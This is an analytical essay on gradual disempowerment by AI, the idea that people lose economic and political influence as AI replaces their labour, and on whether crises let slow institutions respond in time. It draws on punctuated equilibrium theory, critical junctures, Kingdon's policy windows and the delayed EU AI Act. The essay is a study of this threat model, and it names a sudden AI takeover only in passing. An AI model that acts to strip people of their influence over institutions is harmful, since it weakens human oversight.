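# Can crises make slow institutions fast enough? Bursts of institutional change and gradual disempowerment by AI

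## The claim that institutions are too slow, and the reply that crises speed them up

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step, as AI systems take over work and decisions that have so far required people. Unlike the better-known scenario in which a very capable AI suddenly seizes control, it does not require an AI to rebel, and the loss might not happen at any identifiable moment.

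People who take the gradual disempowerment hypothesis seriously disagree about what could prevent disempowerment. Some expect little help from institutions, meaning lasting sets of rules and the bodies that make and enforce them, such as legislatures, regulators, courts and welfare systems. Their slowness argument is that institutions take years to respond to a new technology and AI is developing faster than that, so protection must come mainly from how engineers design AI. The reply from crises is that institutions can move faster in a crisis. The United States government in the 1930s, financial regulators after 2008 and governments facing Covid-19 all made changes that had seemed out of reach shortly before. If so, an institution's ordinary pace is a poor guide to how fast it can change.

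### How people could lose influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) begins with the reasons why states and firms serve ordinary people as well as they do. People vote, strike and choose what to buy, but the paper puts more weight on a reason that is easier to overlook, which is that states and firms cannot run without people. In the United States, payment for labour makes up around 60% of gross domestic product, a share that has held steady for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70%. Governments need taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, and even a dictator needs police officers who turn up for work. This need gives people influence over institutions that does not come from any constitution, and AI could weaken that influence.

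The steps are easier to follow in an invented country. Its insurers and banks start to hand claims and loans to AI systems, because firms that insist on a human signature for every decision lose customers to cheaper, quicker rivals. The systems cost little to copy, whereas a human expert takes years to train, so the practice spreads and the share of national income that goes to wages falls. The finance ministry, which used to rely on taxes on wages, now relies on taxes on the profits of AI companies, so it has lost one of its main reasons to pay for good schools. The interior ministry automates much of its policing and surveillance, which leaves fewer officers who might refuse an order and makes protests easier to foresee and break up. Citizens who have lost their wages ask the state for an income. Even if they get it, they now depend on the state for money and have lost the economic power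 they once had over it.

Elections continue throughout, and economic growth may too. Kulveit and colleagues warn that prosperity could hide the shift. The scenario involves no plot, and every AI system in it may do exactly what its owner asks.

The nearest thing to evidence that governments respond less to citizens they need less comes from rentier states, which live largely on oil or similar revenues instead of taxes on their citizens, and whose rulers are under less pressure to listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues also cite the social scientist Charles Tilly, who argued that the need for labour, taxes and soldiers drove states towards more responsive government. Both suggest the direction of the effect, but not how strong it would be in a country that already has parties, courts and a free press when its revenues change, since laws and habits might long outlast the need behind them. The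 effect would also be hard to measure, because, as Kulveit and colleagues concede, nobody has an outside reference point for judging how well many of these systems serve people now.

### The slowness argument, step by step

The slowness argument adds a claim about time that predates the current wave of AI. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, calls it the pacing problem, which he defined in ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018) as the problem "where the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation". A book that Marchant and two colleagues edited in 2011 had already described it for fields from genetic testing to autonomous robotics. His example in the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021) is nanotechnology. Fifteen years earlier he had sat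 in discussions where some participants insisted that only binding law could govern it, and in 2021 the United States still had no law specific to it. Wallach, a scholar at Yale University, and Marchant argue that hurrying does not help much, because rules rushed out for a new technology will probably be obsolete at once. On their account, the usual methods yield either no regulation or bad regulation.

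This debate rests on a puzzle that David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A technology is easiest to steer while it is young, but nobody knows then what harm it will do. Once the harm is plain, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) takes up a version of this puzzle for AI, the "evidence dilemma" described in an international expert assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Policymakers who act early on thin evidence may impose measures that turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for better evidence, a jump in capabilities may leave them unprepared.

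Delay does harm in the case of disempowerment that it doesn't do elsewhere. Kulveit and colleagues point out that employers of human beings must respect minimum wages and safety standards and pay social security contributions, while AI systems carry few equivalent burdens. Until regulation catches up, AI systems therefore have an advantage in competing with people. Lost influence may also be impossible to recover. Unlike a late seat belt law, which still protects future drivers, a late law to restore people's influence has to pass through a political system in which they have already lost it.

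The last step of the slowness argument is that if rule-makers will be too late ever to govern the technology, we can rely only on what engineers build into it now. This has some merit, because early design choices can last a long time. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of the early internet, whose first engineers wrote protocols for a small community of users who trusted one another. The resulting security flaws still cause harm today.

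Yet the writers who have done most to document the slowness do not draw this conclusion from it. Marchant recommends "soft law", meaning guidelines, codes of conduct and private standards that no court enforces directly but that can still bind in practice. Leading journals, for instance, refuse stem cell papers on research that did not follow agreed standards. He acknowledges the limits of soft law. Of the 634 such programmes for AI that he and a colleague collected, about two-thirds had no public mechanism for ensuring that they delivered what they promised. Kulveit and colleagues want technical research and governance together, and they think it is not enough to align individual AI systems with their designers' intentions. This fits the example of the invented country, where every system was already obedient. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic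 AI Risks*, goes further in the opposite direction from the slowness argument. For Chin, the hazard in a gradual loss of control is AI that is good at many tasks, which most people want. Chin therefore sees little to be done during development and places most of the work later, in how societies adopt AI and meet people's economic needs.

The inference from slow institutions to technical remedies is shaky. But rejecting it makes institutional speed more important, because taxes on AI revenues, mandatory human oversight and income support all have to come from the institutions that may be too slow.

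### Seven years of the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, a general law on AI, shows how long legislation can take. The European Commission, the EU's executive, announced its proposal on 21 April 2021 in *Europe fit for the Digital Age* (2021). The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties for "high-risk" systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review lists AI for employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among these systems, which covers many of the areas where the invented country went wrong.

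Weeks before that date, legislators postponed the duties. The Council of the EU, where national governments vote, gave its final approval on 29 June 2026 and set out the new dates in a press release, *Artificial Intelligence*, from the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service. Stand-alone high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027, and systems inside products such as medical devices until 2 August 2028. The first date is six years and seven months after the proposal, and the second is seven years and three months after it. About half of the wait for the stand-alone duties falls after the Act came into force. In the preamble to the amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), legislators blamed the delay on late technical standards and on member states that were late in setting up their supervision and certification.

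AI developers moved faster. Bommasani and colleagues, writing in June 2025 and relying on the same international assessment, reported that the computation used to train the leading models was growing about fourfold a year. If that rate held from the proposal to December 2027, the amount would grow roughly nine-thousandfold. Computation is only an input, and the number of decisions that firms and ministries hand to machines may grow at a very different rate. A comparison in months may be more useful. In February 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported a substantial probability that its next model would need the stricter safeguards it requires for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. By May it had added such safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

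Even on its original timetable, the Act would have only partly addressed the worry about disempowerment. Its high-risk rules protect health, safety and fundamental rights one system at a time, so a country could comply with all of them and still move most of its paid work to machines.

The EU passed the postponement itself quickly, however. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, and it took effect eight months later, on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline that it moved. The Act had taken more than three years. Legislators used the same amending law to ban AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, a practice that had spread since 2024, and the ban applies from December 2026. They acted quickly in response to a fixed deadline and a visible abuse. But part of what they did quickly was to delay rules, and the Council presented the package as a step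 towards a more competitive Europe, so some of the lateness was a choice and is little evidence of what the EU could have done.

### The reply from crises in four premises

The reply from crises builds on the thought that institutions have speed in reserve. Written out, it has four premises:

1. Institutions change in bursts, so their average pace understates what they can do.
2. Severe problems reliably set off such bursts.
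3. The reforms that result fit the problem and last.
4. Gradual disempowerment by AI would set off such a burst while institutions can still act.

Premise 1 alone exposes a gap in the slowness argument, because a legislature's average speed is not enough to predict what it would do under pressure. Showing that institutions will protect people requires all four premises, and the reply can fail at any of them.

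Bursts of institutional change need not benefit the people who live through them. Kulveit and colleagues grant that states and economies can change radically in a matter of years, but their examples are the seizure of property and the loss of rights.

The difficult word in premise 2 is "reliably". People tend to remember crises that changed the law more than those that changed nothing. Bommasani and colleagues describe a crisis that led to no structural reform. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program that was supposed to count the machines on the internet, and within a day it had compromised 5 to 10% of them. Newspapers covered it widely and a court convicted Morris. The shock came early enough and the remedy was known, but policymakers kept responding to single incidents and left the network's weaknesses in place. By the time the internet was commercial and had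 many owners, the chance to secure its foundations had gone.

Even if a burst does come, premise 3 is open to Wallach and Marchant's warning that hurried rules for a fast-moving technology go out of date at once. The AI Act suggests a further weakness, because a parliament can vote in an afternoon for duties that depend on standards, inspectors and certifiers that do not yet exist.

Premises 1 to 3 describe how institutions behave in crises, so historians and political scientists can check them against the record. Premise 4 is a forecast with no record to check it against, because nobody has yet seen an economy or a state that could do without human participation. It also combines two claims, and one could be true without the other. The first is that disempowerment would produce a trigger, meaning an event, a measured threshold or a political mobilisation that makes institutions treat a problem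 as urgent. Mass job losses might provide a trigger early on, but a slow shift while incomes rise might never do so.

The other claim is that the trigger would come in time, a condition with no real counterpart in a banking crash or an epidemic. Those disasters ruin or kill people, but the government still needs the survivors' taxes and work, and the survivors can still vote it out, strike or refuse to cooperate. Disempowerment would wear down these means of response. Every year without a trigger would leave institutions and citizens less able to notice the problem, agree on an answer and enforce it. If the crisis struck late enough, parliament might still sit and voters might still vote, but with little power to make anyone do anything.

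## Punctuated equilibrium, or why policy stands still and then jumps

Premise 1 of the reply from crises, that institutions change in bursts, comes from punctuated equilibrium theory. The American political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones introduced the theory in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). They borrowed the name from evolutionary biology, where it describes species that barely change for long periods and then change quickly. In policy, a punctuation is a rare, large change after a long period of little change. *The Politics of Attention* (Jones and Baumgartner 2005) tied the theory to how governments process information and prioritize problems.

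American public pensions show the pattern. In 1940, Social Security, the federal pension system, reached only 6% of the elderly. *Policy Punctuations in American Political Institutions* (Jones, Sulkin and Larsen, 2003) describes how Presidents Roosevelt and Truman both pressed for a larger system over the following decade, advisory commissions recommended one, and members of Congress introduced 54 bills on it in 1941 alone. Expansion would have brought in money at first, since new members would pay contributions for years before drawing a pension. But Congress made only two very minor changes, one for seamen in wartime service and one for survivors of veterans killed in the war. Then, in August 1950, Truman signed a law that raised benefits by 77% and extended the system to far more people. Inflation-adjusted spending had grown by 3% the year before. It grew by 25% the next year and 37% the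 year after.

### Why policy usually stays where it is

The theory starts from limited attention. Every year, thousands of conditions change that a government might act on, and ministers and legislators can think about only a few of them. They leave the rest to small communities of specialists, typically the officials of one agency, the legislators on the committees that oversee it and the interest groups with most at stake. These specialists have usually reached a settlement, even if it favours some of them over others. In a separate article, Jones and Baumgartner (2005) summarise three reasons from older research why such people adjust policy in small steps: small mistakes are easy to reverse, everyone wants to know what to expect next year, and overlapping institutions push them to compromise.

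Anyone who wants a larger change runs into friction, the obstacles and veto points that keep a policy from adjusting as the problem it addresses changes. It is easier to get a hearing on a bill than a vote, and easier to get the bill through one chamber of Congress than through both and past the president. Jones and colleagues also count the effort of finding information and the limits of human attention, since people cannot make decisions about a problem they have not noticed. Much of the friction is deliberate. Shafi and Mallinson, in *Evaluating Punctuated Equilibrium Dynamics within a Crisis Context*, point out that democracies need it to prevent the arbitrary use of authority.

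Meanwhile the problem keeps changing. A draft of Baumgartner and Jones's *Politics of Information* (2012) describes "error accumulation," in which policymakers set some information aside because they have too much of it, the neglected information piles up, and they eventually scramble to deal with it. Officials also tend to rely on a few familiar indicators long after these have stopped being a good guide. When they can no longer ignore the mismatch between the indicators and the problem, they have to revise their whole understanding of the problem at once.

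Policy jumps when attention shifts and the specialists lose control of the issue. *Policy Competition and Friction* (Baumgartner, 2015) gives the example of American tobacco policy, which changed because health agencies claimed more and more control over the subject and the specialists who had run the policy lost power, not because the Department of Agriculture slowly came to see smoking as harmful. Once outsiders are involved, attention can build on itself, because politicians watch one another and each one who takes up an issue gives others a reason to do the same. A sudden disaster can start this process, but so can new evidence that nobody can dismiss or a powerful leader's decision to take up the cause.

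### An illustration with two thresholds

A made-up example shows the effect of friction. Suppose that a problem grows by 1 unit a year, and that policymakers do nothing until the gap between the problem and the policy reaches a threshold, then close the whole gap at once. A country with a threshold of 2 changes its policy by 2 units every two years, while a country with more friction and a threshold of 8 changes its policy by 8 units every eight years.

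In the long run, both countries change their policy by an average of 1 unit a year. But in the low-friction country the gap climbs from 0 to 2 and averages 1, while in the high-friction country it climbs from 0 to 8 and averages 4. If the harm is proportional to the gap, people in the high-friction country suffer four times as much.

The illustration partly supports premise 1. The high-friction government can make a change eight times as large as its average yearly change, so its average pace understates what it can do. But the change is that large because the government delayed. The illustration also optimistically assumes that the harm stops when the gap closes and that the government is as able to act in the eighth year as in the first, which gradual disempowerment might make untrue.

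Jones and Baumgartner's draft chapter *Policy Punctuations* models friction with an equation. Without friction, a government's response R is proportional to the signal S, the information that something in the world has changed, so R = βS, where β is the benefit of acting on the information. If acting carries a cost C, the response becomes R = βS − C, and the government does nothing until βS exceeds C. Jones and Baumgartner suspect that in real politics the cost grows with the size of the change, because opponents mobilise against major changes but don't bother to block minor ones, though they concede that nobody knows the exact relationship. The equation deals with one signal at a time, but in the illustration whatever the government ignores this year still counts next year, which is how a delay turns into a jump.

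### How to detect bursts

Researchers study the sizes of policy changes because they cannot measure the gap itself, as there is no common unit for the severity of crime, drought and unemployment. A government that answered every problem in proportion would be responding to thousands of mostly unrelated developments, some good and some bad. By the central limit theorem, the sum of many independent influences tends towards a normal distribution, so its policy changes should form a bell curve. Friction would instead produce a tall peak of changes close to zero, few moderate changes, and "fat tails", meaning more very large changes than a bell curve would have.

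The usual measure of this shape is kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of each value's distance from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. A normal distribution scores 3, and fat tails raise the score. In the illustration, the yearly changes score 1 with the threshold of 2, where years of no change alternate with changes of 2. They score about 6.1 with the threshold of 8, where seven years of no change precede each change. Because of the fourth power, a single extreme value can dominate the result, so many researchers prefer L-kurtosis, which uses the ranked values and is less sensitive to outliers. A normal distribution has an L-kurtosis of about 0.12.

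Jones and colleagues tested the theory on 15 American data sets with 305,486 observations. They first ranked institutions by how hard it is to reach a decision in each. From easiest to hardest, the order was stock markets and elections, newspaper coverage, congressional hearings, presidential orders and laws, and budgets. Then they measured the changes from one period to the next, for example in the number of hearings on each of 19 topics or in the money allotted to each budget category between 1947 and 2000. Every distribution of changes had a kurtosis above 3. The average was 6.4 for markets, elections and news coverage, about 23 for the stages of lawmaking, and 72 for budgets.

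The order was less consistent within these groups. Presidential orders scored 9.8, close to news coverage, and laws scored lower than the hearings that come before them. Jones and colleagues consider kurtosis a flawed measure, and when they fitted curves to the distributions instead, laws were the most punctuated of the lawmaking stages. Budgets again stood out, with the heaviest tails.

The American constitution divides power on purpose, so the pattern might have been peculiar to the United States. Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues (2009), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective*, therefore added Denmark, which has a single parliamentary chamber and strong parties, and Belgium, which is federal and has two chambers. They compared 32 series, 13 American, 7 Danish and 12 Belgian, and again found no normal distribution among them. These are some of their values for L-kurtosis:

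| | Elections | Laws (in Denmark, bills and government reports) | Budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.22–0.30 | 0.25 | 0.48–0.54 |
| Denmark | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.43–0.49 |
| Belgium | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.64 |

Baumgartner and colleagues conclude that friction rises at each step from public input through lawmaking to spending, and that the stage matters more than the country. The contrast between budgets and the earlier stages is hard to dispute, but the rise from input to lawmaking is less certain. In their American data, the four input series and the seven lawmaking series both average 0.26. Their plots of whole distributions support the claim better than these averages do, since the tails get heavier from elections to laws to budgets in all three countries. The Belgian series are also short, with only ten yearly changes per topic.

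For premise 1, this is good evidence that bursts are a normal feature of government in these countries, but weaker evidence about how much governments can achieve in a burst. The budget data record percentage changes, so a small programme that triples counts as a bigger change than a huge one that grows by a tenth. Counting laws by topic does not show whether they worked.

### Friction and its rivals

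Fat tails might arise from the way researchers combine their data. If half of a government's programmes fluctuate mildly and the other half five times as much, and each half follows a perfect bell curve, the combined distribution still has a kurtosis of about 5.6. Jones and colleagues raise a version of this worry, but their result did not change when they repeated the analysis with broader budget categories. Total federal spending from 1800 to 1994, a single series that needs no combining, also has a kurtosis of about 60. *How Robust are Distributional Findings of Punctuated Equilibrium*, a 2014 conference paper, removed potentially misleading series from the federal budget data and found only small differences in the shape of the distribution. Combining programmes may add something to the tails, but it is unlikely to account for values this high.

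It is harder to tell whether friction causes the bursts, because *Policy Punctuations* lists two other mechanisms that would produce the same pattern. One is the cascade, in which people copy one another instead of looking at the problem, as investors do in a stock market bubble. The other is the decisional sieve, a model by the political scientist John Padgett in which officials consider one option after another until they find one that meets all their constraints. The chance that they accept an increase is the chance that they think the programme deserves it multiplied by the chance that they think the fiscal climate allows it. When the climate is hopeless, the chance of an increase is zero, however deserving the programme. When the climate improves, programmes that have waited for years can get large increases at once.

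When friction causes a long delay, the size of the eventual change reflects the size of the neglected problem, as in the illustration. The size of a cascade is not tied to the problem in this way, and politicians who copy one another may overreact to a minor problem or lose interest in a serious one. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot separate friction from cascades, and the two may work together, with a cascade supplying the push that overcomes the friction. The fat tails therefore support the claim that institutions change in bursts, but they do not establish that a burst is in proportion to the problem. Premise 3, that reforms fit the problem, needs separate evidence.

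### Bursts without a shock

In punctuated equilibrium theory, policy can jump without a shock, whereas the reply from crises treats a shock as the trigger. Jones and colleagues compare policy with the plates of the earth's crust, which friction holds in place while pressure builds, until they slip. An earthquake needs no sudden increase in force, and in the threshold illustration the problem grows at the same rate in the year of the big change as in every other year. Their account of the 1950 pension reform likewise describes a decade of blocked demands and no disaster.

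There is some direct evidence for this. Baumgartner and colleagues report an earlier study of French government spending since 1820, in which the fat tails remained nearly as strong after periods of war and foreign occupation were excluded. The study did not exclude depressions or epidemics, so it shows that large changes do not depend on war, but not that they can happen without any shock. New governments do not account for most bursts either. Only six of the 27 largest shifts in the priorities announced in the Queen's Speech, the British government's yearly statement of its programme, came in a new government's first year.

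If pressure alone can produce a burst, a slow loss of influence might build up enough of it, and the reply from crises depends less on a dramatic AI disaster than it seems to. But the threshold for a burst varies. Baumgartner and colleagues argue that it falls when policymakers are already busy with a related problem, as happened with measures that American politicians could link to the "war on terror", and rises when a war or an economic crisis occupies them. It also depends on who governs, because a party may ignore a problem whose victims vote for its opponents.

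A crisis can delay reform as well as speed it up. Fernández-i-Marín, Hurka and colleagues (2019), in *Systemic Dynamics of Policy Change*, studied social, environmental and morality policy and found that economic crises made policy change more incremental. One possible explanation is scarce attention, since a government trying to rescue its banks has little time for anything else. This finding counts against the simple version of the reply, that a crisis loosens institutions in general. A crisis may speed up change on the problem everyone is looking at and slow it elsewhere.

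### What it costs to wait for the burst

In the illustration, high friction produced a larger average gap. E. J. Fagan looked for a similar effect in real countries in *Political institutions, punctuated equilibrium theory, and policy disasters*. Fagan defines a policy disaster as an extremely bad outcome that nobody intended and that better policy could have avoided, and expects countries that let more error accumulate to have more disasters. The 2021 preprint, *Political Institutions, Punctuated Equilibrium Theory and Policy Disasters*, distinguishes disasters of negligence, where policymakers failed to act, from disasters of mistakes, where they acted badly.

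Fagan tested the idea on financial crises and on natural and technological disasters in 70 countries over 60 years. Disaster risk tended to be higher in countries with more veto players (people or bodies whose agreement a change requires) and in countries where information reached policymakers less freely. In Fagan's theory, information matters more than veto players. The countries differ in many other ways, and some disasters, such as a banking crisis that spreads from abroad, may owe little to a country's own institutions. Still, the finding fits the theory and undermines the optimistic version of premise 1, because the institutions that produce the biggest bursts of change may be the ones that let the most damage build up beforehand.

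The emphasis on information is useful for the AI case because information is easier to improve than a constitution is to change. A government that cannot remove a veto player can still collect better figures on how many decisions its ministries have handed to machines. Jones and colleagues also argue against removing all friction, even if that were possible. Too much stability can end in violent disruption, but a government that responded to every signal could not plan ahead or keep any policy in place for long. They suggest regular small disruptions as a middle course, much as frequent small fires in a forest prevent fuel from building up for a catastrophic one.

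### Problems that never reach the threshold

The theory describes a distribution of changes but does not predict when a change will come or in which direction. Jones and Baumgartner accept this limit, and call trying to predict particular events and the responses to them "probably a fool's errand" for now. Seismologists cannot predict the dates of earthquakes either, but a city still benefits from knowing that a long quiet period on a fault does not mean it is safe. Similarly, somebody who wants to have a reform ready when the moment comes can act on the general pattern alone.

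Evidence that policy changes in bursts doesn't show that crises can make institutions fast enough, because the changes also have to protect people. In a distribution of policy changes, the European Union's quick postponement of its high-risk AI rules counts the same as their quick adoption would have. Jones and colleagues did find one hint about direction, which is that growth came in larger bursts than cuts, because governments rush into new fields of activity and withdraw from old ones more cautiously. This mildly favors new protections against disempowerment, but it favors new surveillance powers just as much.

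Some important changes are gradual. Baumgartner cites the spread of no-fault divorce in the United States, which was almost unknown in 1960 and available nearly everywhere by 1980. Lawyers and other professionals slowly came to agree on it, and the law followed without a great political battle. Changing standards among judges, doctors, auditors and civil servants may therefore give institutions a second way to keep up with AI, although this process took two decades for divorce.

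The theory's most serious limit is that some problems never cross the threshold. Attention is so scarce that many proposals fail without meeting any resistance. In a study of American lobbying, Baumgartner and his co-authors found that about a fifth of the cases went nowhere even though no opponents had organised, because nobody had got the issue onto the agenda. A neglected public problem can also persist indefinitely, unlike a financial bubble, which must burst eventually. Baumgartner's example is the stable imbalance between airlines and their passengers. The airlines have a great deal at stake and lobby constantly, whereas each passenger has only a little at stake and leaves the effort to others. Governments eventually corrected their slow response to HIV/AIDS, but only after a massive mobilisation, and Baumgartner stresses that such mobilisation is never inevitable.

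In the threshold illustration, a growing problem is enough to bring about change. In politics, the people harmed, or others on their behalf, also have to turn the harm into pressure. People who lose influence over their economy and state a little at a time could easily end up like the airline passengers, each with too small a grievance in any one year to organise around it.

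## Critical junctures and policy windows

Punctuated equilibrium theory describes the size of policy changes, but it does not explain why one crisis leads to a large reform while a similarly severe one leads to nothing, or why a reform takes the form it does. Two other bodies of research in political science address those questions. Scholars of institutions study critical junctures, short periods in which people's choices have unusually lasting effects. Scholars of lawmaking study policy windows, short periods in which somebody with a proposal has a real chance of turning it into law. Both give reasons to doubt premise 2 of the reply from crises, that severe problems reliably set off bursts of change.

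### When choices count for more than usual

The idea of a critical juncture depends on path dependence, a process in which each step makes it harder to turn back. The economist W. Brian Arthur imagined an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. As more of them settle on the left, the left becomes the safer choice for the rest, until everyone drives there and switching would be difficult. Institutions can become hard to change in the same way, as when millions of people have paid into a pension system for decades.

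Most research on path dependence concentrated on the long periods when institutions are stable. In *The Study of Critical Junctures* (2007), Capoccia and Kelemen looked at the short period in which an institution takes its path. They define a critical juncture as a relatively short time in which people's choices are much more likely than usual to affect the outcome the researcher wants to explain.

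A juncture is "relatively short" compared with the effects that follow from it. Capoccia and Kelemen would accept a decade as a juncture for an outcome a century later, but not for an outcome one year later. Absolute length matters as well, because the longer a period of openness lasts, the more likely old constraints are to return. "Likelier than usual" means likelier than before or after the juncture. During the juncture, economic, cultural and organisational pressures constrain leaders less, and options that were out of the question become feasible. The choices leaders make in this period limit what their successors can do.

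On Arthur's island, a small accident such as a dog running into the road can decide which side everyone ends up driving on. Capoccia and Kelemen consider this a poor model of politics, where ministers, judges and officials steer the outcome. They point out that even the side of the road in Europe often depended more on political decisions than on drivers' habits. A juncture therefore gives more choices to people who already have power, but does not by itself give power to anyone else.

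A crisis that changes one institution may leave neighbouring ones untouched. A country's party system can break up and re-form while its constitution stays the same, so a claim that a crisis was a critical juncture is incomplete unless it specifies the institution. People who argue that crises can make institutions fast enough often skip this step. Even if a banking crash makes banking law easier to change, the same crash, or an AI accident, may not do so for tax law or the rules on automated decisions in ministries.

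Many scholars call a period a critical juncture only if it produced change, but Capoccia and Kelemen also include periods when leaders seriously considered a feasible alternative and then went back to the old arrangement. They call these cases near misses. Researchers who start from a major reform and trace its origins miss these cases, which biases their conclusions. In an earlier book on Europe between the world wars, Capoccia avoided this bias by studying democracies that survived a crisis alongside democracies that collapsed. The usual examples used to argue that crises can make institutions fast enough have the same bias, and a fair count would include cases like the Morris worm.

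Soifer (2009), in *What is a Critical Juncture?*, distinguishes two kinds of cause that people often confuse when they speak of a "crisis". Permissive conditions loosen the constraints on what people can do. Productive conditions make cases diverge while those constraints are loose, and the divergence has to persist after the juncture closes.

Suppose two countries suffer the same banking crash. In both, opposition to state intervention collapses and parliament grants the finance minister emergency powers. In one country, officials have spent years on a scheme for supervising banks, and parliament adopts it. In the other, the only available plan comes from the banks, and parliament adopts a bailout without new rules. The crash was a permissive condition in both countries, so it cannot explain why the outcomes differed. They differed because of productive conditions, namely who had organised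 and what they had prepared. The severity of a crisis is mostly a permissive condition, because a deeper crash makes more options available without determining which one is adopted.

### The problem of hindsight

Critics object that historians can identify critical junctures only after the fact. Capoccia concedes part of this in a later handbook chapter, *Critical Junctures*, where he finds that the competing definitions all refer to events in the distant past, concentrated in a fairly short period, that had a crucial effect much later. People living through such events cannot observe the later effect.

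The objection is more damaging if change is part of the definition. In a well-known study of eight Latin American countries, David Collier and Ruth Berins Collier defined a critical juncture as a period of significant change that the researcher expects to have left distinct legacies. Under that definition, the claim that junctures bring about change could never be false.

Counting near misses as critical junctures removes the circularity, because a juncture can then occur without change. To show that one took place, Capoccia and Kelemen recommend reconstructing the decisions step by step, establishing which alternatives leaders actually had, and working out what would probably have followed if they had chosen differently. Letters, minutes and draft bills from the time can show whether the range of options had widened, so researchers need hindsight only to establish that the effects lasted.

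That is a good defence of the concept for historians, but it does not help anyone who has to act. A minister in a crisis may notice that more is possible than last month without knowing whether this month's decision will last two years or fifty. For the reply from crises, critical junctures help in checking the historical record but are almost no use for forecasting.

### Three streams and a short opening

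The American political scientist John Kingdon developed the idea of policy windows while studying federal policy on health care and transport, according to *Policy Streams and "Windows" of Opportunity*, an open textbook chapter from Maricopa Community Colleges. He published it in 1984 in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) traces the idea to a 1972 theory of organisations as "garbage cans". In that theory, organisations contain, among other things, "solutions looking for issues to which they might be an answer", and people do not start from a problem and then look for an answer.

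Kingdon adapted this picture to government and described three streams that run in parallel, each at its own pace. The problem stream contains conditions that people want officials to deal with. Officials learn of them from indicators such as the unemployment rate, from feedback on existing programmes, and from disasters. The policy stream contains proposals, which specialists draft, criticise and revise for years, often with no prospect of adoption. The politics stream includes which party governs, what organised interests want, and the national mood as elected politicians perceive it.

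A policy window is a short period in which Kingdon's three streams of problems, policies and politics can come together. Somebody has to join them, and he called the people who do so policy entrepreneurs. He described them as "advocates for proposals or for the prominence of ideas" (quoted in Petridou, Sparf and colleagues, *Policy Entrepreneurs, Crises, and Policy Change*). They may be legislators, civil servants, lobbyists or academics.

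A proposal often has to be ready before policymakers pay attention to a problem, whereas textbook accounts of government start with a problem, move on to options and end with a choice. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain that policymakers' attention tends to jump to another problem before anyone has had time to work out options from scratch, so most windows close unused. Cairney (2017), in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, therefore advises having a feasible solution ready before the attention arrives.

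Policy entrepreneurs with a finished proposal have a motive to attach it to whatever problem is in the news, whether or not it fits. *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, gabsherm's blog post on how to prepare for AI crises, cites the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001, after which surveillance proposals that had lacked political support became the core of the Patriot Act within weeks. Readiness helps all advocates, so it makes a reform more likely but doesn't make it fit the problem better, and premise 3 requires a better fit.

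*Assessing and Opening Policy Windows*, a Commons Library guide for campaigners, draws on a summary of Kingdon's book to list reasons why windows close: people may believe the problem is solved or lose hope that anything will happen, the crisis may pass, a key official may leave, or the advocates of change may fail to agree on a single alternative. Chatham House, the London foreign policy institute, adds in a 2026 report on AI governance that interests become entrenched again and that a new crisis may take over. Anyone who misses a window has to wait for another. Hudson's *Policy Windows* quotes a study of German emissions trading that compares this to a space launch, which has to wait until the planets line up again.

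Some windows open on a known date, such as the day a new government takes office, and others open without warning. The emissions study concludes that agendas depend on chance as well as power. Capoccia and Kelemen stress power, but the two views are compatible, since a window may open by chance even if who can use it depends on existing influence.

Cairney warns that Kingdon's concepts are flexible enough to fit most settings, and that most scholars apply them superficially. Researchers can describe any successful reform afterwards as a meeting of the three streams, and they have trouble telling an unused window from the absence of one. The model is more informative when they examine each stream before they look at the outcome, for example by checking whether a drafted bill existed on the day of the disaster.

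### Which disasters concentrate attention

Kingdon thought that problems often need a push before officials notice them, and he called such a push a focusing event. His examples ranged from a plane crash to a powerful symbol or a politician's personal experience, which made the idea hard to test. The political scientist Thomas Birkland narrowed it in 1997. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *During Disaster*, a paper that Birkland co-wrote, set out his criteria for a potential focusing event:

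- It is sudden. Officials have no time to manage the story, and those in charge can plausibly blame chance.
- It is relatively rare. Harm that happens every day, such as most road deaths, stops being news.
- It does harm or reveals that greater harm is possible, so a near-accident at a nuclear plant can qualify.
- The harm falls, or could fall, on a definable place or community of interest, which gives a particular group a reason to organise.
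- Policymakers and the public learn of it at virtually the same time, so that officials cannot settle the matter quietly among themselves.

Birkland calls these events "potential focusing events" because nobody can tell in advance whether an event that meets the criteria will change anything. *After Disaster* compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in the United States. Much of the difference in their effects depended on who had organised beforehand. After earthquakes, seismologists and engineers proposed research and safer buildings to Congress. Hurricanes had no comparable group of advocates, and members of Congress talked mainly about relief. Environmental groups mobilised after oil spills, and the wreck of the tanker Exxon Valdez in 1989 ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. Nuclear accidents drew attention to a field where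 supporters and opponents had held fixed positions for years, and they continued to disagree.

More recent research supports this. Most disasters increase bad publicity and official concern, but many never mobilise anyone to demand a change of policy. DeLeo and colleagues give school shootings in the United States as an example of events that attract attention but seldom change the law. When a subject is bitterly contested, each side fills the debate with its own account of the problem to crowd out the other's. DeLeo and colleagues also cite work by Kristin O'Donovan which suggests that policy windows open through repeated experience of the same failure, and rarely because of a single event.

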